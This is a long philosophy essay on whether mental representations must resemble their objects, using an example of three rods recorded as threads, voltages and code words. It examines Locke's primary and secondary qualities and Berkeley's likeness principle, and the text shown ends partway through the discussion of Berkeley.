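# Must internal representations resemble what they represent? Locke, Berkeley, Putnam, Field and structural resemblance

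## What the question asks

A mental representation is a state inside a person or an animal that stands for something else, usually something outside the head. Cognitive scientists posit such states to explain the behaviour of people and animals, and also of machines. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of a cab coming towards you. You see it and get out of its way, or hail it, although the cab is in the street and whatever controls your movements is inside your body. The usual explanation is that you are in a state that is about the cab. It is much harder to explain how a brain state comes to be about a cab. One very old answer is that the state resembles the cab. It may share some of the cab's properties, or its parts may be related to one another as the cab's parts are.

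Philosophers have argued over that answer for centuries. In 1689, John Locke accepted it for ideas of shape but rejected it for ideas of colour. George Berkeley in the eighteenth century and Hilary Putnam in the twentieth argued that ideas of size resemble their objects no more than ideas of colour do. Hartry Field, a contemporary of Putnam's, gave up on resemblance but insisted that our thoughts still refer to a world that exists independently of us. Interest in the question has revived because people who study brains and artificial neural networks find internal patterns that seem to mirror patterns in the world, and it is not obvious what they may conclude from that.

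### Vehicle and content

Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the vehicle. It can be an idea, a pattern of firing neurons, a vector in a computer or a mark on paper. Its content is what it represents, such as that a cab is coming. A vehicle and its content can have quite different properties. Someone who infers from "John is thinking about a red sports car" that John's thought is red has confused the two. Jacobson reports in *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas* that the historian of philosophy Robert Pasnau calls this mistake the "content fallacy".

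Content can be accurate or inaccurate, and most theorists think any account of representation must allow for this. Martínez's examples of inaccurate content are scrub jays with a mistaken idea of where their food is and a person who believes that a white wall is red. An account must also allow a state to be about something that doesn't exist, such as a tree spirit, and it must allow a state of yours to represent the cab without the cab representing your state.

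What makes a state a representation at all is also a different question from what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, distinguishes a theory of meaningfulness from a theory of meaning along these lines. Resemblance might answer one of these questions reasonably well but fail to answer the other.

### Three records of three rods

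Suppose a workshop has three steel rods and keeps three separate records of their lengths.

| Rod | Thread | Voltage | Code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 cm | 0.1 V | plum |
| 2 m | 2 cm | 0.4 V | ash |
| 3 m | 3 cm | 0.9 V | fig |

The threads are the most rod-like. They differ in length from the rods, but their lengths stand in the same ratios. Someone who lays the two shorter threads end to end finds that together they match the longest, and can conclude without touching a rod that the two shorter rods will together match the longest rod. But that person must already know that the threads stand for these rods, and that length counts and colour and weight don't. To get an answer in metres, they must also know the scale. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about tailors' swatches. A swatch is a sample of a cloth's colour and texture but not of its size or shape, and,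 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) explains, this depends on the system within which tailors use it.

The voltages have no length, but they preserve the order of the rods' lengths. A longer rod always gets a higher voltage, so a simple circuit that picks out the highest of the three voltages also picks out the longest rod. The voltages don't preserve ratios or sums. The longest rod is three times as long as the shortest, but its voltage is nine times as high. The two shorter rods together are as long as the longest, but their voltages add up to 0.5, not 0.9. To recover the lengths, a user needs to know that each voltage is a tenth of the square of the length in metres. For a voltage of 0.4, multiplying by ten and taking the square root gives a length of 2 metres. This rule recovers every length, even though the ratios of the voltages differ from those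 of the lengths.

The code words differ from one another, as the rods do, but share little else with them. Sorting the words alphabetically puts the middle rod's word first and the shortest rod's last. Someone with the lookup table can answer every question that the threads can help with, probably faster, but without the table they can tell at most that there were three rods.

So "like" covers two different relations. Property resemblance, the ordinary kind, holds when a vehicle and the thing it represents have the same property, as when both are square. Structural resemblance holds when the relations among a set of vehicles preserve the pattern of relations among the things they represent. The threads have some of both, although the only property of length they share with the rods is having a length at all. The voltages have only structural resemblance, and it is weak. The code words have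 neither to any significant degree. Structural resemblance belongs primarily to sets, because a single voltage, such as 0.4 volts, has no order to preserve. It also comes in degrees, because a set of vehicles can preserve order without preserving ratios.

Galileo used a diagram that shares structure, but not properties, with what it represents. He wanted to prove that a body accelerating steadily from rest to a speed *v* in a time *t* goes exactly as far as a body moving at *v*/2 for the whole of that time. The diagram, which Cummins describes in the same book's chapter on similarity, contains a triangle whose height stands for *t* and whose base stands for *v*, and a rectangle of the same height whose base stands for *v*/2. Both areas are *vt*/2, and since the areas stand for the distances, the distances are equal. No line traces the path of a body. Cummins counts the diagram against the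 idea that representation rests on similarity, since a line is nothing like a speed. Yet on his own account the diagram works because the laws of geometry constrain the lines and areas in the way the laws of nature constrain the times, speeds and distances. That looks a lot like structural resemblance, so the example seems to count only against the demand for shared properties.

### Necessary, sufficient, or some help

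The claim that representation depends on resemblance can mean three things. It can mean that resemblance is necessary, so that a thing represents only what it resembles, or that resemblance is sufficient, so that a thing represents whatever it resembles. It can also mean only that resemblance sometimes helps settle what a representation is about, once other conditions are met. An argument against one of these claims can easily fail to refute the others.

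The code words, and language generally, seem to show that representation doesn't require resemblance. Blumson (2014), in *Resemblance and Representation*, calls it a platitude that words are connected to what they represent by arbitrary convention and pictures by resemblance, as with his name and his portrait. (The book defends the claim about pictures, which many philosophers reject.) A defender of necessity can reasonably reply that "plum" stands for the shortest rod only because somebody drew up a table and somebody can read it, and those people already have thoughts about rods. Cummins quotes John Haugeland, a philosopher of cognitive science, on why thoughts can't get their meaning in the same way. The sound "horse" means a kind of animal because English speakers mean that by it, but if our thoughts also meant what they do because we meant something by them, the explanation would be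 circular. The serious version of the necessity claim therefore concerns only vehicles that don't get their meaning from someone's thoughts, and the question is whether something like an arbitrary code could have content with nobody around to consult the table.

The claim that resemblance is sufficient for representation is much harder to defend. The 2 cm thread resembles any other 2 cm thread far more than it resembles a steel rod, but it doesn't represent the other threads. Goodman observed the same of paintings, which resemble one another more than they resemble their subjects. The lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* give his conclusion that no degree of resemblance is enough for reference and that almost anything may stand for almost anything else. Resemblance is also symmetric, so the rod resembles the thread as much as the thread resembles the rod, but the rod isn't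 a record of the thread.

William of Ockham had raised another difficulty in the fourteenth century. He argued that a picture of Socrates is no more a picture of Socrates than of someone extremely similar to him. King's *Rethinking Representation in the Middle Ages* illustrates this with a photograph that fits Socrates and his twin brother equally well. The same problem arises for the threads if there is a second 2-metre rod on the workshop shelf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation in Medieval Philosophy*, Ockham's solution was that a direct cognition is of one thing rather than another because that thing caused it, however closely the other resembles it.

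I suspect most people would accept the remaining, modest claim about the threads, that once somebody has linked this bundle of threads to that set of rods, the lengths can determine which thread corresponds to which rod. Whether anything like this happens in minds is an open question. *Objective Similarity and Mental Representation* (2013) points out that philosophers have discredited the idea that similarity plays a role in representation, while psychologists routinely appeal to similarity to explain why a representation guides behaviour successfully. The paper proposes counting only the structural matches that causal processes bring about, so that similarity contributes to representation without fully accounting for it.

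### Where the idea came from

The resemblance view has roots in Aristotle's account of perception. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle wrote that a sense can receive "the sensible forms of things without the matter", as wax takes the imprint of a signet ring without the gold. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas extended the account to thought. When you think of a daffodil, the form of the daffodil is in your intellect. But if the same form is in both places, the daffodil ought to be about your thought as much as your thought is about the daffodil. Aquinas replied that the form is present differently in each, really in the flower and only "intentionally" in the mind. King finds the reply ingenious but complains that Aquinas never properly explained what intentional presence is.

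Strictly, having the same form is not the same as being alike, and King criticises Cummins for conflating the two. A form might be in the mind without anything there that we would independently call a likeness. But some medieval authors did want likeness, and William Crathorn took it literally, holding that a soul that sees a colour is itself coloured. His contemporary Robert Holcot replied that Crathorn's soul must then be a chameleon.

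Jacobson warns against reading modern ideas back into this tradition. She thinks Aristotle, Aquinas and later David Hume did not take a perception to be about a quality in the modern sense. They thought that the mind takes on the quality itself, more or less as a sample does, and "John has a sample of something red" does imply that the sample is red. If she is right, the content fallacy is a fallacy only for people who already separate vehicle from content. The Stanford entry on medieval philosophy traces that separation to Henry of Ghent and John Duns Scotus, near the end of the thirteenth century.

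The idea that representations resemble what they represent appealed to so many people mainly, I think, because likeness seems to need no interpreter. Two things are alike or not whatever anyone thinks about them, so a likeness in the head could apparently be about a cat without a second mind in there to interpret it. Cummins explains the appeal in terms of usefulness. You can't manipulate a cat in your mind, only an idea of one, and it is hard to see how that idea could teach you anything about cats unless it were like them. You can let a salt shaker stand for a pitcher and a pepper shaker for a batter, but a film of the two players will teach you a lot more about batting.

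The idea that likeness fixes content is less appealing on inspection. A cartoon cat is made of ink and isn't furry. It looks like a cat to us, so the likeness already depends on a mind. If we insist on properties that vehicle and thing really share, the brain is a problem, because no red sphere appears in it when you look at a red ball. Mistakes are a problem too. Suppose someone cuts the second thread at 1.5 cm. We want to call it a bad record of the 2-metre rod, but if likeness alone fixes content, it is a perfectly good record of some 1.5-metre rod. Cummins makes this point about astronomy. Ptolemy's followers pictured the motions of the planets wrongly, and a strict similarity theory would imply that they weren't picturing the planets at all. A structural view avoids the problem about red spheres, because order can be preserved without any shared length, as with the voltages, but it doesn't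 by itself solve the problem about error.

"Resemblance theory" and "similarity theory" are the usual names for the view that a vehicle represents a thing because it resembles that thing. "Picture theory" can serve as a looser name, since pictures are the most familiar candidates for representing by likeness. But the phrase is much better known as the name of Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory of language, on which a sentence pictures a possible fact because its elements fit together as the things in that fact would. Someone could accept this theory and still deny that an idea of a cat resembles a cat in any way.

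### The main rivals

If likeness doesn't make a state about something, other relations might. On causal accounts, a state's content depends on what causes it. Vision researchers call a structure in a frog's brain a motion detector because it fires when something moves in the frog's field of view. By the same reasoning, 0.4 volts stands for a 2-metre rod if a sensor always produces that voltage in response to one. Field's account of reference is causal. As Martínez explains, the crudest version has its own problem with error. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both produce the same state, the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light" and is never wrong. Teleological accounts are meant to fix this by tying content to biological function. A bee's dance means that there are flowers in a particular place, even if there often aren't, because the occasions when bees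 did find flowers explain why bees still dance. On functional accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes them, a state's content depends at least partly on its role in thinking, meaning which other states lead to it and which it leads to.

Sentence-like accounts are slightly odd members of the list because they describe what sort of vehicles minds use but leave open what connects those vehicles to the things they represent. The best known is Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, which holds that mental vehicles are symbols that combine by grammatical rules, and such symbols need not resemble anything. Fodor used causes to explain what connects the symbol for a horse with horses.

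## Locke on which ideas resemble their causes

Locke held that ideas of shape resemble their causes and ideas of colour do not, although he thought that bodies cause both in much the same way. His argument takes up about ten pages of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), in Book II, chapter viii. Wilson (2016), in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls them the most influential and heavily discussed treatment of the distinction between primary and secondary qualities in the history of philosophy. Locke treated them as a digression and apologised for his "little excursion into natural philosophy".

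### Ideas, qualities and powers

Locke uses "idea" for whatever the mind perceives in itself when it senses or thinks, and "quality" for a power in a body to produce an idea in a mind. A snowball's powers to give us ideas of white, cold and round are qualities in the snowball, and the sensations they produce are ideas in our minds. Locke warns that he will sometimes speak of ideas as if they were in things, when he means the qualities. This habit causes some of the most puzzling sentences in the chapter.

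Locke's primary qualities are solidity, extension, shape, motion or rest, and number. (His lists vary a little, and some include texture, the arrangement of a body's particles.) He identifies them by four marks: a body can't be without them; it keeps them through every change, however violent; we perceive them in every piece of matter large enough to perceive; and we can't conceive of a smaller piece without them.

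Locke says that secondary qualities, such as colours, sounds, tastes and smells, are "nothing in the objects themselves, but powers to produce various sensations in us". A body has these powers because of the primary qualities of its tiny parts. Locke compares them with the sun's power to whiten wax. People suppose that the sun contains something like the warmth they feel, although nobody supposes that it contains anything like the whiteness it produces in wax. Locke thinks that the sun's warmth is only a power too, just like its ability to whiten wax.

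Locke complicates the distinction between primary and secondary qualities by defining every quality as a power to produce ideas, which makes roundness a power too. The usual response is that secondary qualities are merely powers, while primary qualities are also something more. Wilson thinks this creates as many problems as it solves. For instance, if qualities in general are powers over minds, a body could lose a quality because minds had changed, even though the body hadn't.

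In section 15 Locke claims that ideas of primary qualities "are resemblances of them, and their patterns do really exist in the bodies themselves", but that ideas of secondary qualities don't resemble those qualities at all. When you see a round brown table, your idea of roundness resembles something in the table, but your idea of brownness doesn't. The table is still brown, as Wilson reads Locke, because it really has the power to give people that idea, even though this power is nothing like the sensation it causes.

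### Matter as small moving parts

Locke's account of which ideas resemble their causes draws on the corpuscular theory, which he knew well from the chemist Robert Boyle, his mentor for a time. The theory holds that the material world consists of minute particles whose size, shape and motion explain everything bodies do. On the older Aristotelian view, a quality passed from the thing to the perceiver, which more or less guaranteed that the perception resembled the thing.

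Corpuscularians did not appeal to travelling qualities, and Wilson gives two reasons why they doubted that bodies have colours or tastes as people ordinarily understand them. First, it was unclear how a particle too small to sense could have a quality that consists in how it looks or tastes. Second, size, shape and motion seemed enough to explain everything we observe, including how bodies look and taste.

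Locke applies the theory to sight. Particles too small to see must travel from an object to the eye and set up a motion, which the nerves carry to the brain, where it produces an idea. A violet gives us ideas of blue and of a sweet scent because particles with particular shapes, sizes and motions strike our sense organs. Allen, in *Mechanism, Resemblance and Secondary Qualities*, argues that Locke owed as much of this to René Descartes as to Boyle. Descartes had already claimed that colours in bodies resemble our sensations of them no more than a sword resembles the pain of a wound. Locke took detailed notes on Descartes's physics as a student, though he also made fun of Descartes's comparison of light to tennis balls.

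### Wheat, fire, manna, porphyry, almonds and water

Locke uses a grain of wheat to explain what makes a quality inseparable from matter. If we divide the grain in two, each half still has solidity, extension and shape, and can still move. If we go on dividing until the parts are too small to see, they must still have all of these qualities. Antony Eagle, in lecture notes on the chapter, takes inseparability to be a quality's survival through any amount of division. Each part keeps some shape or other, though not the shape of the whole grain. But a visible crumb of wheat also has some colour or other, so the example alone doesn't distinguish shape from colour. Allen finds the missing step elsewhere in the *Essay*, where Locke reports that sand and pounded glass look transparent under a microscope. If so, our senses don't find colour in every piece of matter. Even if they did, Locke could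 still say that we can conceive of a particle without colour but not of one without shape.

Fire feels warm from a distance and causes pain close up. Since it produces both sensations in the same way, Locke asks what reason anyone has for saying that the warmth is in the fire and the pain is only in us. He asks the same question about manna, a sweet plant sap that people then took as a medicine. Everyone agrees that the manna's shape and motion are really in it, and that the sickness and stomach pains it can cause are not. But its whiteness and sweetness are effects on the eyes and palate, just as the pains are effects on the gut, so anyone who says the sweetness is in the manna must explain why the pains aren't in it too. These examples show that a body can cause a sensation without containing anything like it, but they don't prove that nothing in a body is like sweetness or warmth. The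 comparison with pain can also misleadingly suggest that whiteness exists only in the mind, whereas Locke's official view is that snow really does have the power to look white.

Porphyry is a hard rock with red and white in it. Its colours vanish when you block the light and return when you let the light back in. Locke thinks it plain that the stone has no colour in the dark, and asks whether anyone can believe that the light makes a real alteration in it. The stone has, night and day, an arrangement of particles that makes us see red or white when light rebounds from it. Allen suggests that Locke was probably arguing against a view that the English atomist Walter Charleton attributed to some scholastics, that colours literally detach themselves from a body when the light goes. Boyle thought the question open enough to test. He and a friend skilled in optics looked for whiteness in snow in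 the dark, and neither could find that the snow had any light except what it received.

Locke's porphyry argument is weaker than it looks. Wilson observes that Locke's own physics allows light to rearrange the particles on the stone's surface, so the answer to Locke's question could be yes. Also, if red is a power to look red in the light, as Locke defines it, the stone still has that power at midnight, and only our idea of red disappears in the dark.

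In Locke's shortest example, pounding an almond turns its clear white colour dirty and its sweet taste oily. A pestle can only rearrange the almond's parts, so the colour and taste must depend on how those parts are arranged. Wilson takes Locke to be answering people who doubt that the corpuscular theory can explain such changes, and sees no direct support here for the claim about resemblance. Wilson seems right, because someone who believes the almond has a real whiteness can agree that pounding changes its texture and add that a new real colour comes with the new texture.

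Water is the most persuasive case, because Locke gives a mechanism. The same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. It can't be both hot and cold, so at least one of those feelings must be unlike anything in it. Suppose, then, that to feel warmth is to have the motion of the particles in one's nerves speeded up, and to feel cold is to have it slowed down. If the particles in the water move faster than those in your left hand and slower than those in your right, the water will feel warm to the left and cold to the right. Locke adds that shape never behaves like this, since nothing feels square to one hand and round to the other. (Berkeley would deny that there is any such contrast between heat and the primary qualities.)

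### The argument from impulse

Allen argues that Locke's proof comes before these examples, where many readers have looked for it. The abridgement of the *Essay* that Locke published in 1688 and a draft from a few years earlier both contain the distinction and the claim about resemblance, but of these examples they include only the wheat. In the *Essay* itself, the fire, manna, porphyry, almond and water come after Locke has stated his theses, which he says are easy to draw from what came before. Wilson reads the chapter the same way. The argument in the earlier sections goes roughly as follows.

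1. Every body has solidity, extension, shape, number, and motion or rest, and we can't conceive of a body without them.
2. We can conceive of such bodies acting on one another only by impulse, meaning that one pushes another on contact.
3. The things we see don't touch our minds. Imperceptible particles must therefore travel from them to our eyes, and a motion must continue along the nerves to the brain and produce ideas there.
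4. The same process can produce ideas of colour, taste and smell. God can attach these ideas to motions that are nothing like them, as he attaches pain to the motion of steel through flesh.
5. So the colour of a body is only a power to produce a sensation in us, and this power depends on the primary qualities of the body's particles.
6. So nothing in the body is like the sensation of red.

The last step does not follow from the others, which show at most that nothing in the body *need* be like the sensation of red. A body could still have, in addition to its working parts, a redness that has no effects. Allen defends the step with two principles that Locke accepts elsewhere, that nothing comes from nothing and that a cause must have at least as much "perfection" as its effect. On Allen's account, these principles mean that shapes and motions could not generate a real quality of an altogether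 different kind. Few people would now rely on the principle about perfection. Without it, Locke can still argue from economy that our ideas of red give us no reason to believe in a redness that plays no part in causing them.

Isaac Newton's *Principia* challenged the premise about impulse during Locke's lifetime by describing a gravitational attraction between distant bodies. By 1699 Locke had conceded to Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, that gravitation proves God has given bodies ways of acting that we can't derive from our idea of body. In the fourth edition of the *Essay*, in 1700, he removed the explicit requirement of contact. Allen asks why, if bodies act in one way that we can't conceive, they shouldn't also act by means of their colours. He concludes that Locke's argument is invalid because it infers how bodies are from how we conceive of them. Yet Locke, unlike Descartes,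 thought our conception of matter was obscure, because we don't understand what holds a body's parts together.

Still, the argument doesn't depend on impulse. Any physics that traces sensations of red to properties other than redness would support it equally well, and later physics has tended to do so.

Locke's positive thesis, that ideas of qualities such as shape resemble their causes, is much less secure. On his account, a square red tile gives you ideas of a square and of red in the same way, by sending particles to your eye and causing a motion along your nerves. That motion needn't be square. If God can attach an idea of red to a motion that is nothing like it, he can presumably do the same with the idea of a square. Locke does mention a square thing when he explains your idea of a square, whereas he explains your idea of red using only the size, shape and motion of particles. Whether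 this difference amounts to a resemblance depends on what he meant by "resemblance".

### What "resemble" could mean

Jacovides (1999), in *Locke's Resemblance Theses*, reads Locke as literally claiming that ideas of primary qualities resemble those qualities and that ideas of secondary qualities do not. He thinks that other scholars look for a different meaning out of charity, because the literal claim strikes them as absurd, and he devotes half of the article to arguing that it was plausible in Locke's time.

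Locke writes in the *Essay* that a circle or square is the same "whether in idea or existence". In a later chapter he compares the understanding to a dark closet with small openings that let in "external visible resemblances" of things outside. In a review of Jacovides's *Locke's Image of the World* (2017), Matthew Stuart explains that Jacovides treats Locke's visual ideas as mental images of a sort one could draw on paper. Jacovides also thinks Locke kept the scholastic assumption that a physical quality can be present in a perceiver in a special, mental way. Wilson defends a similar view. When we draw the sun as round, the picture is round, and Wilson suspects Locke thought our idea of the sun is round too.

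On this reading, an idea can have colour as much as shape. A drawing of the sun can be both yellow and round, and perhaps an idea can be too, in whatever way ideas have such properties. But the sun itself has a roundness that matches the idea's but no matching yellowness.

Shape is a favourable case for the literal reading because, unlike size, it stays the same when the scale changes. Wilson mentions the objection that his idea of something a metre long can't itself be a metre long, because his head is too small. One could answer that the idea need only have some length, as a 1 cm thread does, but then it resembles a two-metre rod in that respect just as much as a one-metre rod. Solidity is an even harder case, because a solid body keeps other bodies out of the place it occupies and an idea of solidity doesn't keep anything out.

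Allen objects that Descartes gave nearly the same argument and also said that ideas of shape resemble shapes, but held that ideas are states of a soul that has no extension, so they can't be square. Antoine Arnauld, a follower of Descartes, complained that a yellow or green soul would need a surface for the colour to cover, which is close to Holcot's joke about the chameleon. If the argument didn't commit Descartes to square ideas, it doesn't commit Locke to them either. That is fair, but Locke may have believed in them anyway, and Allen agrees that Locke took no position here on what ideas are. Stuart questions the talk of mental images itself, which he doesn't find very helpful. He also isn't sure that he can see anything as an array of colour patches, which is how things look on Jacovides's reading of Locke.

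Other scholars, among them Jonathan Bennett, take the thesis to be about what explains our ideas. Cummins developed a version of this reading in *Two troublesome claims about qualities in Locke's essay* (1975). He treats Locke's talk of resemblance, and of qualities being "really in" bodies, as a way of stating what Bennett calls the analytic thesis and the causal thesis. Roughly, the analytic thesis is that to call a thing red is to say that it has a power to cause a certain sensation, and the causal thesis is that the primary qualities of its particles cause that sensation. An idea of a square then "resembles" its cause in the sense that "square" correctly describes the idea and also explains why we have it. For red, we need different words to describe the idea and to explain its cause. Cummins adds that Locke did not count secondary qualities as genuine qualities, because mere powers don't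 explain anything. For example, saying that snow looks white because it has the power to look white is not very informative.

The explanatory reading requires no more likeness than the argument from impulse can establish, and it doesn't imply that ideas can be square. But it fits the wording of the *Essay* less well. Locke has already explained how bodies cause our ideas before section 15, where he presents the point about resemblance as a further conclusion. If "resemble" only repeats the causal claim, it is hard to see what he thought he was adding. Jacovides goes further. He thinks Locke first argues that nothing in bodies is like our ideas of colour, and concludes from this that colours are merely powers. Wilson and Allen think Locke instead argues from powers to the lack of resemblance, and the order of his sections supports their reading.

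Allen suggests a third meaning, on which an idea resembles a quality if it gives us an intelligible conception of that quality. Our idea of shape lets us understand what shape in a body is and how one body could push another because of it, whereas our idea of red leaves us, as Descartes put it, ignorant of what in the body we are seeing. This reading agrees with Locke's remark in section 23 that, when bodies are big enough for us to perceive their primary qualities, we have an idea of the thing "as it is in itself". It also explains why Locke cared about resemblance in a book about knowledge. But as Allen emphasises, Locke found solidity and the communication of motion obscure too, so the difference in intelligibility between shape and colour can't be as sharp as the contrast the two theses draw.

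The dissertation *John Locke on the Resemblance Theses and the Primary-Secondary Quality Distinction* (2003) describes a tradition according to which Locke reached his view by introspection, by noticing how ideas of sense represent things. But introspection alone can't explain how he reached it, because Locke says that most people take the whiteness in snow to match their idea of it perfectly, and they can introspect as well as he can.

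The literal reading fits Locke's words better, though the explanatory one fits his argument better. Wilson is probably right that Locke had no deep account of the positive thesis, since he was mainly arguing against the belief that all simple ideas resemble something in bodies.

### Ideas as signs of powers

Locke didn't think that an idea has to resemble something to stand for it. In section 7 of the same chapter he says that most ideas of sensation are no more like things outside us than words are like the ideas they call up. In chapter xxx he asks which ideas are "real" and which are fantasies, and he counts whiteness and coldness as real even though they aren't images of anything in snow. He says God meant such ideas as marks for telling things apart, and that they do this equally well whether they are constant effects of something in the things or exact resemblances of it. He requires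 only that things of the same constitution steadily produce the same idea.

In *Of Adequate and Inadequate Ideas*, the next chapter of the *Essay*, Locke calls an idea adequate if it perfectly represents whatever the mind takes it to stand for. Ideas of colour are adequate in this sense. The idea of white stands for a power in sugar or paper to produce that very sensation, so it can't fail to represent that power perfectly. Locke even calls such ideas copies, using the whiteness of the paper he is writing on as his example, so a copy in his sense evidently doesn't have to resemble the original. Ideas of substances such as gold are inadequate. People intend them as pictures of things as they really are, but they are mostly lists of powers, such as the power to look yellow or to dissolve in a certain acid, and nobody knows all the powers that gold has.

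In a famous thought experiment in chapter xxxii, Locke supposes that a violet gives one man the idea that a marigold gives another, and the other way round. Both men would sort flowers and use the words "blue" and "yellow" in the same way, and Locke says that neither man's ideas would be false. (He thinks people's ideas are in fact nearly always alike, but his account doesn't depend on this.) So it doesn't matter which sensation goes with violets, any more than it matters that the shortest rod's code word is "plum". Locke's ideas of colour are very nearly an arbitrary code, and the code works without anybody consulting a table, because the texture of the violet produces the right idea every time. Locke thinks God assigned the ideas to the textures, and he appeals both to God's purposes and to regular causation to explain why the ideas are good signs. A modern causal theorist would have to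 explain this by causation alone.

On this account, simple ideas can't be wrong, because Locke says that each one represents only the power that produced it. Sugar can taste bitter to a man with a fever, an example Locke uses for another purpose. By his account the bitterness corresponds to a power that sugar has over feverish people, so it is as accurate as the usual sweetness. A white wall under a red lamp raises the same problem for crude causal theories, but Locke accepts the result. He attributes error to judgement. People go wrong when they combine the weight of tin with the colour of gold and judge that nature contains such a metal, or when they judge that an idea resembles something it doesn't. This explains mistaken beliefs about metals well, but it is less satisfying for the fever, because the sugar seems to taste wrong to the patient even if he makes no judgement about it.

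Locke was not a picture theorist about ideas of colours, sounds, tastes and smells, since he denies that they represent things by resembling them. His view of shape is less clear, because he says that ideas of shape are resemblances but doesn't say that this is why they stand for shapes. When he writes in chapter xxx that constant causation is enough for simple ideas, he makes no exception for those of primary qualities. This suggests that causation determines what an idea of a shape stands for, and that the resemblance also lets us know what the thing is like in itself. Jacovides's reading is compatible with this. According to Stuart, Jacovides thinks Locke took from the scholastics the view that representations are especially informative when they resemble their objects, which is a weaker claim than that they must resemble them.

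A defender of the traditional label could reply that in these later chapters Locke is asking whether ideas represent things well, not what makes them represent anything at all. They could add that if every simple idea represents only a power, the idea of a square represents a power to cause ideas of squares, whereas Locke plainly wants it to represent squareness. Perhaps the idea represents the shape, and not just the power, because it resembles the shape, though Locke never says so. If he did believe this, he was a picture theorist about primary qualities only, and his theory depended on the positive thesis, the one Berkeley and Putnam later attacked.

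## From colour to size and mass: Berkeley's argument and Putnam's version of it

George Berkeley agreed with Locke that nothing in bodies is like our ideas of colour. He thought the same was true of our ideas of size and shape, and he concluded that there is no matter, only minds and their ideas. In 1981, Putnam wrote that Berkeley was right about size but wrong to deny matter. He blamed the error on an assumption he found in both Locke and Berkeley, that an idea represents a thing by resembling it.

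### Berkeley's argument

Berkeley gave the argument in the opening sections of *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), and again in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), in which Hylas defends matter and Philonous speaks for Berkeley. "Matter" here means something that has size, shape and motion, doesn't perceive anything, and exists whether or not anyone perceives it. The argument goes like this:

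1. An idea represents a thing only by resembling it.
2. An idea can be like nothing but another idea.
3. Matter, if there were any, would not be an idea.
4. So no idea represents matter.

Berkeley takes the assumption about resemblance from his opponents and doesn't defend it. In section 8 of the *Treatise* he imagines someone who admits that ideas exist only in minds but suggests that they are copies of things outside the mind. He replies that an idea "can be like nothing but an idea".

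Strictly, the conclusion doesn't rule out matter, because matter could exist without any idea representing it. But Berkeley adds that we can think about bodies only through ideas, so if no idea represents matter, a person who claims that matter exists hasn't said anything intelligible.

Berkeley himself made exceptions to the assumption about resemblance. He thought no idea can be like a mind, because ideas are passive and minds act, yet he thought we understand talk about minds perfectly well. He also held that what we see is a sign of what we would feel if we reached out, although he thought visual and tactile ideas are completely unlike each other. So why couldn't an idea be a sign of matter in the same way? Berkeley can answer that we learn the connection between sight and touch by having both kinds of idea, whereas nobody has ever experienced matter on its own and noticed which ideas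 accompany it. That is a reasonable answer, but it appeals to how we learn what signs mean, not just to resemblance.

### Why an idea could be like nothing but an idea

Philosophers call step 2 the likeness principle. Berkeley thinks that anyone who examines their own thoughts will find it impossible to conceive of a likeness except between ideas. He supports this with a dilemma about the things our ideas supposedly copy. If we can perceive them, they are ideas, since ideas are all we ever perceive. If we can't, we have to say that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something intangible, and Berkeley asks whether that makes sense.

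Locke could resist both halves of the dilemma. On his account we perceive a table by having an idea of it, which doesn't make the table an idea. And it sounds odd to say that a colour resembles something invisible, but less odd to say that the far side of the Moon had round craters, like the ones we can see, before a spacecraft photographed it in 1959. Berkeley would reply that this only means someone in the right place would have seen round craters. But then the likeness principle depends on his view of what it is for a body to be round, which is the point in dispute.

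In the *Dialogues*, Philonous adds that our ideas of a thing change whenever our distance from it or the medium between us and it changes. He asks how something so variable could copy something fixed. But an artist's sketches of a statue also change as the artist walks round it, and each may be a good likeness from one side.

A better defence of the principle is that we find likenesses by comparing two things, and we can never compare an idea with a thing we aren't perceiving. This shows that we couldn't check whether an idea resembles an unperceived body, but a likeness can exist that nobody can check. A photograph of Socrates would resemble his twin even if nobody had ever met the twin.

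The principle is most convincing as a claim about property resemblance. If what makes an idea square is how something looks or feels, then an unperceived thing can't be square in that way. It is less clear that relations among ideas can't match relations among bodies. The three voltages in the workshop have no length, but their order matches the order of the rods, and Berkeley says nothing in these sections that rules out such a match.

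### Shape and size in the same position as colour

Berkeley's other arguments are meant for people who already believe colours exist only in the mind. In section 10 he says he can't form an idea of an extended, moving body without giving it some colour or other sensible quality. If shape can't be separated from such qualities even in thought, he argues, it must exist where they do, in the mind. The words "or other sensible quality" matter because a person blind from birth can think of a cube as hard or cold without giving it a colour.

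The argument has two weaknesses. First, we may be able to conceive of a colourless cube even if we can't picture one, and a geometer can reason about a cube without attending to its colour. Second, Berkeley needs the premise that colours exist only in the mind, which Locke never quite conceded, because he counted colours themselves as powers in bodies. If colour in that sense is inseparable from shape, both could be in the body.

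In section 11, Berkeley says everyone agrees that great and small, swift and slow, are relative to the perceiver. He infers that extension outside the mind would be neither great nor small, and motion neither swift nor slow, and concludes that they would be nothing at all. But the workshop's 2-metre rod can have a definite size without being great or small in itself. It is twice as long as the 1-metre rod, and anyone who lays the short rod along the long one will find that it fits twice, whatever their eyes are like.

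Berkeley makes a similar point about number in section 12. The same length is one, three or thirty-six, depending on whether you count yards, feet or inches, so he infers that number is the mind's own creation. Somebody does have to choose the unit, but after choosing feet they have no further choice about the number.

### The mite's foot

Locke had claimed that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, but that a shape never feels different to the two hands. Berkeley answers in section 14 that a thing's shape and size do look different to the same eye from different places, and to different eyes from the same place. He adds that motion also varies with the perceiver, since it would seem slower to someone whose ideas followed one another faster.

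The *Dialogues* have more memorable examples. A mite's foot is barely visible to you, but it must look fairly large to the mite and like a mountain to some still smaller animal. The foot can't have all of those sizes at once. Philonous also suggests looking at an object with one eye bare and the other at a microscope, so that it seems small, smooth and round to one eye but large, uneven and angular to the other. Hylas can't find an answer when Philonous argues that if the two hands in the water show that there is no heat in it, the two eyes show that there is no shape or extension in the object.

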